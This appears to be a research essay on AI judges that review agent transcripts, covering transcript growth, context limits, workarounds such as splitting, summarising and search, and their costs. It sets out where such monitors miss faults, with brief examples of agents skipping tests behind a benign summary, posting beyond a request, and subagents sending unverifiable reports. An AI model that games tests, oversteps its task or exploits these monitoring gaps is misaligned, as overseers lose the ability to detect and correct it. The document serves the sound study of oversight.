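With maximum effort, Sol came within 1.5 points of the human reviewers on runs far longer than those in AgentProcessBench. This is the best evidence so far that a reasoning judge can handle reading more than 100,000 tokens in full. But the list of subgoals makes the task easier, as a detailed rubric would.

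Much of Sol's ten-point gain from reasoning made up for an unusually poor start, since without reasoning it scored almost eight points below the smaller Terra. Going from no reasoning to medium effort added 9 points for about 1,600 more output tokens per run, while going from medium to maximum added just over 1 point for about 8,400 more. Terra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that a small budget may cut a model's reasoning short before it becomes useful.

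More reasoning made Sol worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for example because the menu option it called for did not exist. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort, compared with 91.6 for the human reviewers. The annotators judged subgoals infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. Reasoning seems to have led Sol to dismiss real obstacles, whereas it sometimes led Fan and colleagues' judges to find faults that weren't there. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect of reasoning simply by making a judge stricter or more lenient.

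Reasoning is at least cheap on long transcripts. At maximum effort, Sol wrote almost six times as many tokens as without reasoning, but the total cost rose by only 32% because most of the cost came from reading the transcripts.

The *OSWorld-Pro* results show that reasoning makes a judge better on long runs. They don't show whether it narrows the gap between long and short runs, because the paper doesn't break the results down by run length. Evidence on that gap is thin and mixed. Reasoning helped on TRAIL's very long transcripts, but it changed GPT-5.6's accuracy by only about one point in Subramanian's comparison of answers about long texts. In Martin and Roger's test, which had the longest inputs, reasoning made up for only part of the loss.

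## How fast transcripts grow compared with what judges can use

A reasoning judge can do well on computer-use runs of about 145,000 tokens, but transcripts will soon be too long for it if they grow faster than its usable context. Testing this requires measuring transcript length, and the token totals that providers report are many times larger than the actual length.

### Tokens billed and tokens in the transcript

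An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so the provider counts the same text repeatedly. The transcript in the date filter example is only 8,000 tokens long, but the model reads 41,250 tokens of input over seven calls. It reads 3,000 tokens on the first call, 3,300 on the second and 7,950 on the seventh.

If each of n steps adds g tokens, then

transcript length = g × n

total input = g × (1 + 2 + … + n) = g × n(n + 1)/2

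The total input is therefore (n + 1)/2 times the transcript's length. Doubling the number of steps doubles the transcript's length but roughly quadruples the total input.

The best public data on transcript growth come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues), which collected 4,265 sessions that 43 developers ran in Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is one continuing conversation with the agent and may contain many requests. The sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens, an average of 12.9 million each, more than any context window mentioned so far could hold.

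Nearly all of that is repetition. Providers cache text that the model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Cached text accounts for 52.6 billion of the tokens. The remaining 2.34 billion come to 549,000 per session, but even these include a lot of old text, because the cache expires if the developer pauses for too long and the model then has to process the whole history again.

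Zhu and colleagues measured how much text was new by taking the growth in context from each step to the next and subtracting what the model itself had written. They found 5.3 times as many uncached tokens as new ones. Dividing the 549,000 uncached tokens by 5.3 gives about 104,000 new tokens per session. Adding the model's 44,000 tokens of output gives an average transcript of about 150,000 tokens. The billed input is therefore more than 80 times that length.

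This estimate could be off by tens of thousands of tokens. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 3.8 instead of 5.3, which would put the new input at 114,000 or 144,000 tokens, depending on whether the 3.8 includes the new tokens. The calculation behind the 5.3 also seems to omit the first step of each session, and including it would add about 16,000 tokens. But a judge couldn't read all of the output, because the logs store the model's reasoning in encrypted form. For Codex, reasoning makes up 41% of the output. The average readable transcript probably has between 125,000 and 190,000 tokens.

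The average session has 84 steps, so the formula gives a billed input of about 42 times the transcript's length. The real figure is about twice that because a few sessions are extremely long. For example, two sessions of 10 and 158 steps also average 84, but their combined input is 75 times their combined length, and nearly all of that input comes from the longer session.

### How long transcripts are

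In the TraceLab sessions, the opening prompt was roughly 16,000 tokens, and each step that lengthened the context added about 1,800 tokens on average, including the model's output. These figures give a rough idea of how transcript length varies across the sessions.

| Session | Steps triggered by a tool result | Estimated transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15 | 40,000 tokens |
| 90th percentile | 135 | 260,000 |
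| 99th percentile | 1,107 | 2 million |

At this rate, a session passes a million tokens after about 550 steps, so between 1% and 10% of the sessions would be too long for a judge with a million-token window. These include the longest 1% of sessions, which must account for at least 15% of all the steps that tool results triggered.

Single requests are much shorter. At the 99th percentile, a request sets off 86 such steps, or about 155,000 tokens of new text. A developer who only wants to judge the latest request therefore rarely has a length problem, unless the verdict depends on something earlier in the session.

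TraceLab's developers recorded their own day-to-day research work, so their habits may be unusual. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a much larger study by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examined a sample of 13.5 million sessions from GitHub Copilot's coding agent during one week of June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls, almost the same as in TraceLab, but the average was 41, about half of TraceLab's. The difference in averages comes from the longest sessions.

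Both studies also counted compactions, in which the agent replaces its earlier context with a summary. In TraceLab, 9.7% of sessions had at least one, and those sessions averaged 3.7. In the Copilot data, 7.8% of sessions had one, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens.

The 44% overstates the share of text in sessions with a compaction, because it counts text again each time the model re-reads it. The share of model calls is a better guide, since each call adds a roughly similar amount of new text. Sessions with a compaction accounted for 37% of calls, averaging about 193 each, compared with 28 for the other sessions.

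A judge may be able to read a whole transcript even if the agent's context was compacted. In the Copilot data, the context was typically 66% full when it was compacted, and some models have much smaller windows than others. At TraceLab's 1,800 tokens per step, a session of 193 calls comes to about 350,000 tokens, which a judge with a million-token window could read in full. TraceLab also shows the effect of window size on compaction. Codex, where the context levelled off near 231,000 tokens, compacted 18.4% of its sessions, while Claude Code, where it could exceed 900,000, compacted 4.5%.

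### Why a transcript can outgrow any window

An agent needs only enough context to choose its next step, while a judge may need anything that happened during the run. Compaction separates the two. Suppose an agent compacts its context whenever it reaches a share u of the window W, and each compaction removes a share d of the context. After k compactions, the length of the full record is between

u × W × [1 + (k − 1) × d] and u × W × [1 + k × d]

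In the Copilot data, the median compaction removed 73% of the prompt (d). With u at 66%, one compaction implies a record 0.7 to 1.1 windows long. Most of the compacted Copilot sessions were compacted only once, so their transcripts may have been no longer than the window of the agent that produced them. The session with the most compactions had 40, which implies a record more than 19 windows long.

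The same calculation gives a rough figure for Codex in TraceLab, if its compactions also removed 73%. The sessions that Codex compacted averaged 4.2 compactions, which implies a record of 800,000 to 950,000 tokens. That would barely fit in a million-token window and leave little room for reasoning. At the 99th percentile, with 34 compactions, the record would be almost six million tokens.

Subagents, which the main agent starts for part of a task, can lengthen the record even without compaction because each has its own context window. If ten subagents each use 200,000 tokens and send back a one-page report, the main agent reads ten pages, but the full record is more than two million tokens long. A judge that reads only the main agent's transcript can't tell whether a subagent's report was honest.

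In mid-2026, this was still uncommon in ordinary coding. In TraceLab, 0.8% of Claude Code's tool calls and less than 0.1% of Codex's started a subagent. Model calls in the Copilot data overlapped only slightly, with a median of 1.15 running at once in turns that had any overlap. But these studies cover developers working interactively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that some multi-agent systems already operate for hours without human involvement. Agents working in parallel can fill many context windows in the time a single agent takes to fill one.

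A run that lasts for days can produce a transcript of almost any length, limited only by how much its owner is willing to spend. But elapsed time alone is a poor measure of transcript length. The longest 1% of TraceLab sessions stayed open for more than 206 hours, yet across all sessions, 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the developer. At the 99th percentile, the model spent only 3.9 hours generating text.

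### Whether transcripts are getting longer

Few measurements of transcripts have been repeated over time.

One of them concerns the text added per step. SyFI TraceLab, the project's website, has since published figures for a larger pool of sessions. Among steps where the context grew, the average growth rose from 1,719 to 1,856 tokens for Claude Code and fell from 1,838 to 1,824 for Codex. If the larger pool includes all the earlier steps, the newly added ones average about 1,970 tokens for Claude Code, 15% more than the earlier ones, and 1,800 for Codex, 2% less. Steps are therefore not getting much longer, so any rapid growth in transcripts must come from agents taking more steps.

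Anthropic's study of autonomy measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, a rate of doubling about every three and a half months. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

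The flat median may hide some growth, because Claude Code was gaining users quickly and newcomers give it less freedom. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The median can stay flat even as each user's turns get longer, if new users keep arriving. But the overall distribution matters more than individual users' trends to a company that has to judge all the transcripts.

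Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, but the session average was over 100 in about 2% of sessions and over 500 in one session in 2,300. At TraceLab's rates, a prompt that sets off 500 actions adds roughly 750,000 tokens. The study doesn't report whether these numbers rose over time, but it estimates that the value of the average session, measured by what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%. If length rose in proportion to value, transcripts would double in length about every 17 months, but the study doesn't show that it did.

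These figures also leave out sessions in which a program, rather than a person, calls Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Some of the longest transcripts probably come from these sessions, because no one is there to interrupt.

Newer models may also need more or fewer tokens for the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, each of which attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench four times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking was much the same on tasks that every model solved and tasks that every model failed, so the differences come from how the models work. Token use in this sample seems to depend more on who developed the model than on how recent it is. GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.2 both used relatively few tokens,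 while Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both used far more.

These totals count repeated input, so they exaggerate differences in transcript length. Bai and colleagues report that one run of a task could use 30 times as many total tokens as another. If input grows with the square of the number of steps, the longer transcript would be only about five and a half times as long.

Some of that length is waste, which a better model could avoid. The most expensive runs were more likely to open and edit the same files repeatedly, and were no more successful than runs of intermediate cost. Models also tended to use more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on the tasks that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. An agent that recognised sooner when it was stuck would produce shorter transcripts, especially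 for the failed runs that developers most want to diagnose.

### Task duration as a stand-in for length

People who expect transcripts to grow quickly often point to the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take, in hours, to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

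The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, called their time horizon, is now growing faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

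METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that the agent works for a week. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to how much text an agent produces. In Bai and colleagues' data, experts' estimates of difficulty correlated only weakly with token use (Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means identical orderings). About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that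 take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Suppose that transcript length L grows as a power of the human time H that a task takes:

L ∝ H^α

If H doubles every 3.6 months, L doubles every 3.6/α months. With α = 1, transcript length doubles as fast as the horizon. With α = 0.5, it doubles every 7.2 months, and with α = 0.3, every 12 months. No one has measured α on long tasks, so even a precise growth rate for horizons is little help in estimating how fast transcripts grow.

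Transcript length also depends on what people ask models to do, which the horizon doesn't measure. Anthropic points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at almost five hours when the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the horizon is in human time and the turn length is in machine time. But the median turn didn't lengthen in those months even as models became more capable, so longer horizons don't automatically produce longer transcripts.

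### The race as a ratio

Let R be the length of a transcript divided by the judge's usable context. When R is above 1, the transcript is longer than the judge can read at the accuracy the developer needs. If transcripts double every d_T months and usable context every d_C months, then after t months

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(t/d_T − t/d_C)

The following invented cases all start with a transcript three times as long as the usable context.

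| Transcripts double every | Usable context doubles every | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.75 |

In the first case, transcripts grow 16-fold and usable context fourfold, so the ratio of transcript length to usable context quadruples. In the last, the rates are swapped and the ratio falls below 1 after 19 months. Whether the transcript ever fits depends only on the growth rates, though the starting ratio affects when. Even a small difference between the rates is enough to decide the outcome if it lasts, but not if it reverses every year or two.

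The formula uses one transcript length and one usable context for every question, but the actual ratio varies widely on any given day. At a required score of 90, for example, Claude Mythos 5's usable context on GraphWalks was about 300,000 tokens for chains of links and the full million for direct lookups. Comparing the estimated TraceLab transcript lengths with these two figures gives the following ratios.

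| TraceLab session | Ratio for chains of links | Ratio for direct lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 90th percentile | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 99th percentile | 7 | 2 |

The median transcript fits easily in both cases, but the 99th-percentile transcript, which is about 50 times as long, fits in neither. A usable context just long enough for the median would have to double between five and six times to cover the 99th percentile. Whether transcripts are outgrowing what judges can use therefore depends heavily on which transcripts a developer has to judge.

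These ratios are probably too favourable, since judging is harder than GraphWalks. If a judge's usable context were only 32,000 tokens, even the median transcript would be slightly too long.

### Which side the evidence favours

The best reason to expect transcripts to outgrow what judges can use is that transcripts have no fixed maximum length. A larger context window lets an agent keep more in view, and compaction and subagents let the transcript grow beyond that window. People also give agents less freedom than they can handle, so transcripts could get much longer even if models don't improve. The leading general models still have context windows of about a million tokens.

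Cost will slow this growth but is unlikely to stop it. Re-reading cached history accounted for 60% of the estimated cost of the TraceLab sessions, so developers have a good reason to keep an agent's context short. But they can shorten it with compaction, which makes the next step cheaper without shortening the full transcript.

On the other side, the typical transcript shows no sign of rapid growth. The median turn has stayed the same length, and each step adds little or no more text than before. Usable context, by contrast, rose very quickly up to mid-2025 according to Epoch AI's figures, and one new model can raise it several-fold at once. More capable agents may also finish the same work in fewer steps. If that reduction offsets the extra steps that more ambitious tasks require, transcripts will stay about the same length.

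The data don't show whether transcripts are growing faster than judges' usable context, because neither growth rate in the formula has been measured for judging. Turn duration, task value and time horizons are only indirect evidence about transcript length, and the growth rates they imply range from zero to doubling every few months. The published series on usable context use reading tests, and no one has repeated the same long-transcript judging test often enough to establish a trend.

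For years, some transcripts will likely remain too long for a judge to read in full. These come from sessions with dozens of compactions and runs with many subagents, which already far exceed a million tokens. They are a small share of all runs, but they probably include many of the most expensive and least supervised ones, where a missed fault could do the most damage.

Measuring transcript growth directly would not be difficult. Zhu and colleagues have released their data with a timestamp for every step, so a researcher could calculate the monthly median, 90th and 99th percentiles of new tokens per session. Following the same developers over time would show whether sessions are growing because tasks are getting longer or because the group of users is changing. The researcher could then run one judging test on the same long transcripts with each new generation of models to measure how fast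 the transcript length that judges can use is growing.

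## Whether workarounds still beat a full read by a stronger model

The longest transcripts exceed any judge's context window, so they need a workaround. Most transcripts would already fit in a million tokens, and for those developers can choose between a full read and a workaround. A workaround can still be necessary if the judge is less accurate when it reads everything at once or if a full read costs too much.

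Progress in models can remove one of these reasons and leave the others, so workarounds may always be necessary for one reason but not for another. A longer window lets more transcripts fit, but the judge may still miss a fault halfway through. A stronger model may catch the fault but cost more per token. A price cut doesn't help a transcript fit or make the judge more accurate.

### The main workarounds

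In splitting, a program cuts the transcript into pieces, a judge examines each piece, and the program combines the verdicts. In summarising, a model first condenses the transcript, and the judge reads only the summary. Pruning removes parts that seem irrelevant, such as long tool outputs, and leaves the rest unchanged. A searching judge is an agent that uses tools to open selected parts of the transcript. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), for example, is a GPT-5.5 agent that goes through a run's steps over several turns and views images one at a time.

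A tool-using judge can also open the files the agent produced, which may contain information missing from the transcript. This would help on a ten-step run too, so better results from such a judge don't prove that length was the problem. The most useful comparisons give the same model the same transcript twice, once to read in full and once with the workaround.

### From hundreds of requests to one

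*OSWorld-Pro* first split each run for its judge, but later switched to a full read. The judge labelled every step of a computer-use run against a list of subgoals. The runs averaged 55 steps and 9 subgoals, and the longest had 149 steps.

Their first design sent a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, with further requests whenever a step targeted the subgoal. A run with k steps and m subgoals needed at least k × m requests, or about 500 for an average run. The requests could run in parallel, but the judge could not use the fact that the subgoals had to be completed in order. It would also have read each screenshot about nine times, using roughly 1.3 million input tokens per run instead of 145,000.

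The second design sent one request per step, and each request listed the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This needed only k requests, but they had to run one after another, which was slow. The researchers noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier requests, so they put the whole run into a single request.

| Judge, at maximum reasoning effort | Subgoal completion judged correctly | Average F1 score for step labels | Cost of 305 runs | Cost per run |
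|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 82.0 | $249.60 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.9% | 80.9 | $155.04 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.2% | 75.7 | $15.45 | $0.05 |
| Human reviewers | 95.6% | 95.4 | | |

The cheapest setting, Luna without reasoning, cost $9.53 for all 305 runs. Human annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per run.

The researchers published no scores for the two designs they dropped, so their choice shows that a full read was practical and accurate enough for their purpose, but not that it was more accurate than splitting. On subgoal completion, though, a workaround could add little, because Sol already scored close to the human reviewers.

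There is more room for improvement in judging whether a step made progress, where Sol's F1 score was 74.7 and the reviewers' was 94.1. But a workaround might not close that gap, because part of it comes from ambiguity in the question. If an edit adds the requested feature and also a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it made progress or that it didn't.

Only the GPT-5.6 models could do the full read. Screenshots could bring requests to 500 megabytes, and the Claude, Gemini and open-weight models that the researchers tried returned errors about request size, image count or the context window. Whether a transcript fits therefore depends on more than its token count. Providers can raise limits on file size and image count without improving the model, so this is probably the easiest of the three reasons to remove.

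### Searching and reading the same computer-use runs

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges, both reading the full transcript and searching it. Annotators recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, and the researchers swapped the instructions within each pair. After the swap, each recording shows competent work that narrowly fails the instruction it is paired with, such as a logo with a pentagon where the user wanted a triangle. The median recording has 121 steps.

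For the full read, a judge model received up to 300 screenshots and actions in one request. For the search, the same model worked inside a coding agent such as Codex and chose which screenshots to open. The table shows results on the 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound runs accepted and the share of faulty runs rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, full read | Balanced accuracy, search | Sound runs accepted | Faulty runs rejected |
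|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 56% → 72% | 81% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 86% → 67% | 47% → 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 70% → 66% | 85% → 90% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 95% → 77% | 44% → 52% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94% → 75% | 62% → 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 63% → 62% | 57% → 32% |

The other two models were close to chance with either method. Search clearly helped GPT-5.5, which became better at both accepting sound runs and rejecting faulty ones. It mostly made the next four judges in the table stricter, so they caught more faulty runs but also rejected more sound ones. On the 683 easier items, six of the eight models did better with the full read, though one by only 0.1 points.

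GPT-5.5's 12-point gain may overstate the value of search. For the full read, Lù and colleagues merged the screenshots in groups of four for some judges, but not for GPT-5.5. The judges given merged screenshots took the top four places among the full readers, and one of them, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5. This suggests that the way the screenshots were presented affected the scores, so some of GPT-5.5's gain from search may have made up for a poor presentation. The searching judges also ran in different programs, and moving GPT-5.5 from Codex to another one changed its score by 3.7 points.

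The best judge with search scored 3.3 points higher than the best judge that read the full transcript, but with 528 items that gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini scored 69.2% with search and GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% with the full read, so a weaker model with tools can match a stronger one without them.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, compared five of them on three benchmarks and also found uneven gains. Judgment Labs, which sells a searching judge, has published mixed results too. In the post *Agent Judge*, Gujjar and Li compare how accurately judges detect unsupported claims in the company's own traffic. GPT-5.4 was 74% accurate when it read the whole transcript and 69% accurate when it searched with Codex. The company's product scored 76% with its initial rubric and 86% after five rounds of refining the rubric. The post doesn't give the number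 of transcripts, so these figures are at most a hint that a better rubric can matter more than search.

### Indexes and pipelines for finding faulty steps

Workarounds have beaten a full read by more when the judge has to find the faulty steps in a coding run. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns the raw log into a tree-shaped index. A step that only looks at files is filed under the current state of the code, while a step that changes something opens a new branch. Each entry briefly summarizes what the agent intended and what happened. The judge moves through the tree, requests evidence and names the faulty steps.

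| Model | F1, raw log | F1, CodeTracer | Tokens, raw log | Tokens, CodeTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.8 | 48.0 | 58,500 | 31,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 46.6 | 105,100 | 56,800 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 46.1 | 83,400 | 44,600 |

The index more than doubled every model's score and nearly halved its token use. DeepSeek V3.2 with the index did far better than GPT-5 with the raw log, so the index mattered much more than the choice of model.

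CodeTracer probably didn't win by overcoming length. With it, GPT-5 gained 32 points on the easy runs, where the raw log took 38,200 tokens, and 23 points on the hard ones, where it took 86,600. If length were the main obstacle, GPT-5 should have gained more on the longer runs. The index probably helps because it shows which steps changed the code and what followed from each change. CodeTracer also looks for faults within one stage of the work, and the annotators labelled failures by stage, so it may suit this benchmark unusually well.

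*TRAJDEBUG* used a longer pipeline, in which a model compresses every step at three levels of detail, looks for errors step by step, works out which errors the agent later repaired, and picks the critical one from the rest. With the same Qwen model, the pipeline averaged 34.1% accuracy, compared with 25.7% for a single prompt, but it used 1.38 million tokens per run instead of 34,530. Running the single prompt 40 times and taking the most common answer used slightly more tokens than the pipeline and reached 29.6%.

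The single prompt didn't include the full transcript, however, because the researchers cut every step to 2,048 characters and the whole run to 16,384 tokens. When they gave the pipeline similarly truncated text instead of compressed text, its accuracy on the customer-service and coding runs fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, well below the single prompt's 30.1%. The experiment is good evidence that compressing a transcript is better than truncating it, but not that compressing is better than reading it all.

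### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a more general workaround. A program stores the long input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model its length and how to access it. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and call a language model on the pieces. It saves the results in other variables and can combine them with more code, so the full text never has to enter its own context.

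Two of the tasks resemble judging, though none is a judging task. OOLONG requires labelling almost every line of an input and aggregating the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries. BrowseComp-Plus requires finding the answer to a question across 1,000 documents. The table shows GPT-5's scores; the recursive calls went to the smaller GPT-5 mini.

| Task | Input tokens | Full read | Repeated summarising | Code only | Code and recursive calls |
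|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | Does not fit | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |

The first two inputs fit easily in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, yet the workaround was still more accurate than the full read. On OOLONG, searching with code alone scored 8 points below the full read, because the model needed the recursive calls to interpret each line. The summarising method barely improved on the full read on these two tasks, but it used GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, to write the summaries.

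The method depends on the model writing good code. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score rose from 36 to 48 with recursive calls, but fell to 26 when the called models could make recursive calls of their own, because their syntax errors spread. Costs also vary widely. On OOLONG, a full read by GPT-5 cost $0.14 per question, while recursion cost $0.43 on average. Across the tasks, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median full read, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

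These results are strong evidence that workarounds beat full reads for GPT-5, a model from 2025. They are weaker evidence for the models of late 2026, which may do much better at 32,000 or 131,000 tokens without a workaround. The recursive method can have a model process every piece of the input, while the memory systems that mostly lost to a full read in AgentLongBench use only what a search retrieves.

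### What each workaround loses

Splitting can separate the steps that together make up a fault. Suppose a program cuts a transcript at random points into pieces of c tokens. The chance that two steps d tokens apart fall in the same piece is

P = max(0, 1 − d/c)

When a transcript is split into pieces of 100,000 tokens, two steps 30,000 tokens apart land in the same piece 70% of the time. In the date filter example, the edit that broke the export and the skipped test are 300 steps apart, or about 540,000 tokens, so they never share a piece. One judge sees an ordinary edit, and another sees an agent skipping a test for no clear reason. Overlapping the pieces helps only with steps no further apart than the overlap.

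*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows a related loss when models judge an action without seeing what followed. Six models scored the same actions twice, once seeing only the run up to that point and once seeing the whole run. With the whole run, all six gave higher scores to early actions that turned out to help later. Some of that increase may be hindsight, since a complete run also suggests whether the agent succeeded.

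Splitting a transcript into more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm, just as having more steps does. Splitting should work best for faults visible in a single step, like the harmful actions in Martin and Roger's test.

Even an accurate summary loses whatever its writer considered unimportant. "Adjusted the test settings; all tests pass" is an accurate summary of the skipped test. Developers can reduce the risk by telling the summariser to copy certain things word for word, as *TRAJDEBUG* does for constraints, numbers and error messages. But Zhang, Kraska and Khattab point out that repeated summarising assumes some early details are safe to forget. In a transcript, it may not be clear which ones until the end.

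Filtering has the same weakness. TRAJDEBUG dropped the true critical step from its candidate list before the final choice in 58% of 869 runs. When the step was still on the list, the pipeline picked it 45.5% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the single prompt on the same runs. The final stage could still choose a step outside the list if it found strong evidence, which recovered many of the dropped steps.

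A judge that searches a transcript can miss faults it doesn't look for. In one AgentHorizon run, the user asked for a project update, but the agent posted it to a company-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7, judging with tools, called the run a success. A judge that only checks whether the agent posted the update will find that it did and may stop there. GPT-5.5 rejected the same run, so a searching judge can catch such faults, but it has to consider what the agent might have done beyond the request. Search is very reliable, however, when a fault has a known form. A line of code can list every refund that lacks an eligibility check, no matter how long the transcript is.

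### What a full read costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page lists $0.10. Leaving out the output, one read of an 800,000-token transcript costs

0.8 × $8 = $6.40 with Fable 5.2

0.8 × $0.10 = $0.08 with SubQ Savant

The table compares these with three workarounds. The search example assumes that Fable 5.2 makes 20 calls and opens 5,000 new tokens before each call. Those 100,000 tokens cost the full price when first read and $0.20 per million when re-read from the cache. In the summary example, Savant reads the transcript and writes a 20,000-token summary for Fable 5.2 to judge.

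| Method | Input cost per transcript | Input cost of a million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Full read by Fable 5.2 | $6.40 | $6.4 million |
| Splitting, with Fable 5.2 reading every piece | Slightly over $6.40 | Slightly over $6.4 million |
| Search by Fable 5.2 | $0.99 | $990,000 |
| Summary by Savant, verdict by Fable 5.2 | $0.24 | $240,000 |
| Full read by Savant | $0.08 | $80,000 |

Splitting a transcript doesn't save money, because the judge still reads every token. The methods that save money either skip some of the text or give it to a cheaper model.

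Few transcripts are that long. At the TraceLab median of about 40,000 tokens, a full read by Fable 5.2 costs $0.32, or $320,000 for a million transcripts. A full read also costs much less than the run itself. At Fable 5.2's prices, the average TraceLab session would cost about $8.60 to run, and reading its transcript of roughly 150,000 tokens once would add $1.20, or 14%. Further questions are cheap while the transcript stays in the cache, at $0.16 each for the 800,000-token transcript.

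Whether a full read is too expensive therefore depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A company might well pay $6.40 to check an agent's two days of work on its payment system, but not to check every routine session.

Savant's price removes most of the cost objection, and its four-million-token window removes the problem of fit for all but the longest transcripts. But its accuracy as a judge of long transcripts is unknown. A developer could have it read everything and send only the suspicious transcripts to Fable 5.2. If Savant flagged 5% of a million 800,000-token transcripts, the input would cost

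$80,000 + 50,000 × $6.40 = $400,000

That is a sixteenth of the cost of having Fable 5.2 read them all. But Fable 5.2 never reads the faulty runs that Savant misses. If Savant caught 80% of the faulty runs and Fable 5.2 confirmed 90% of those, the two together would catch 72%.
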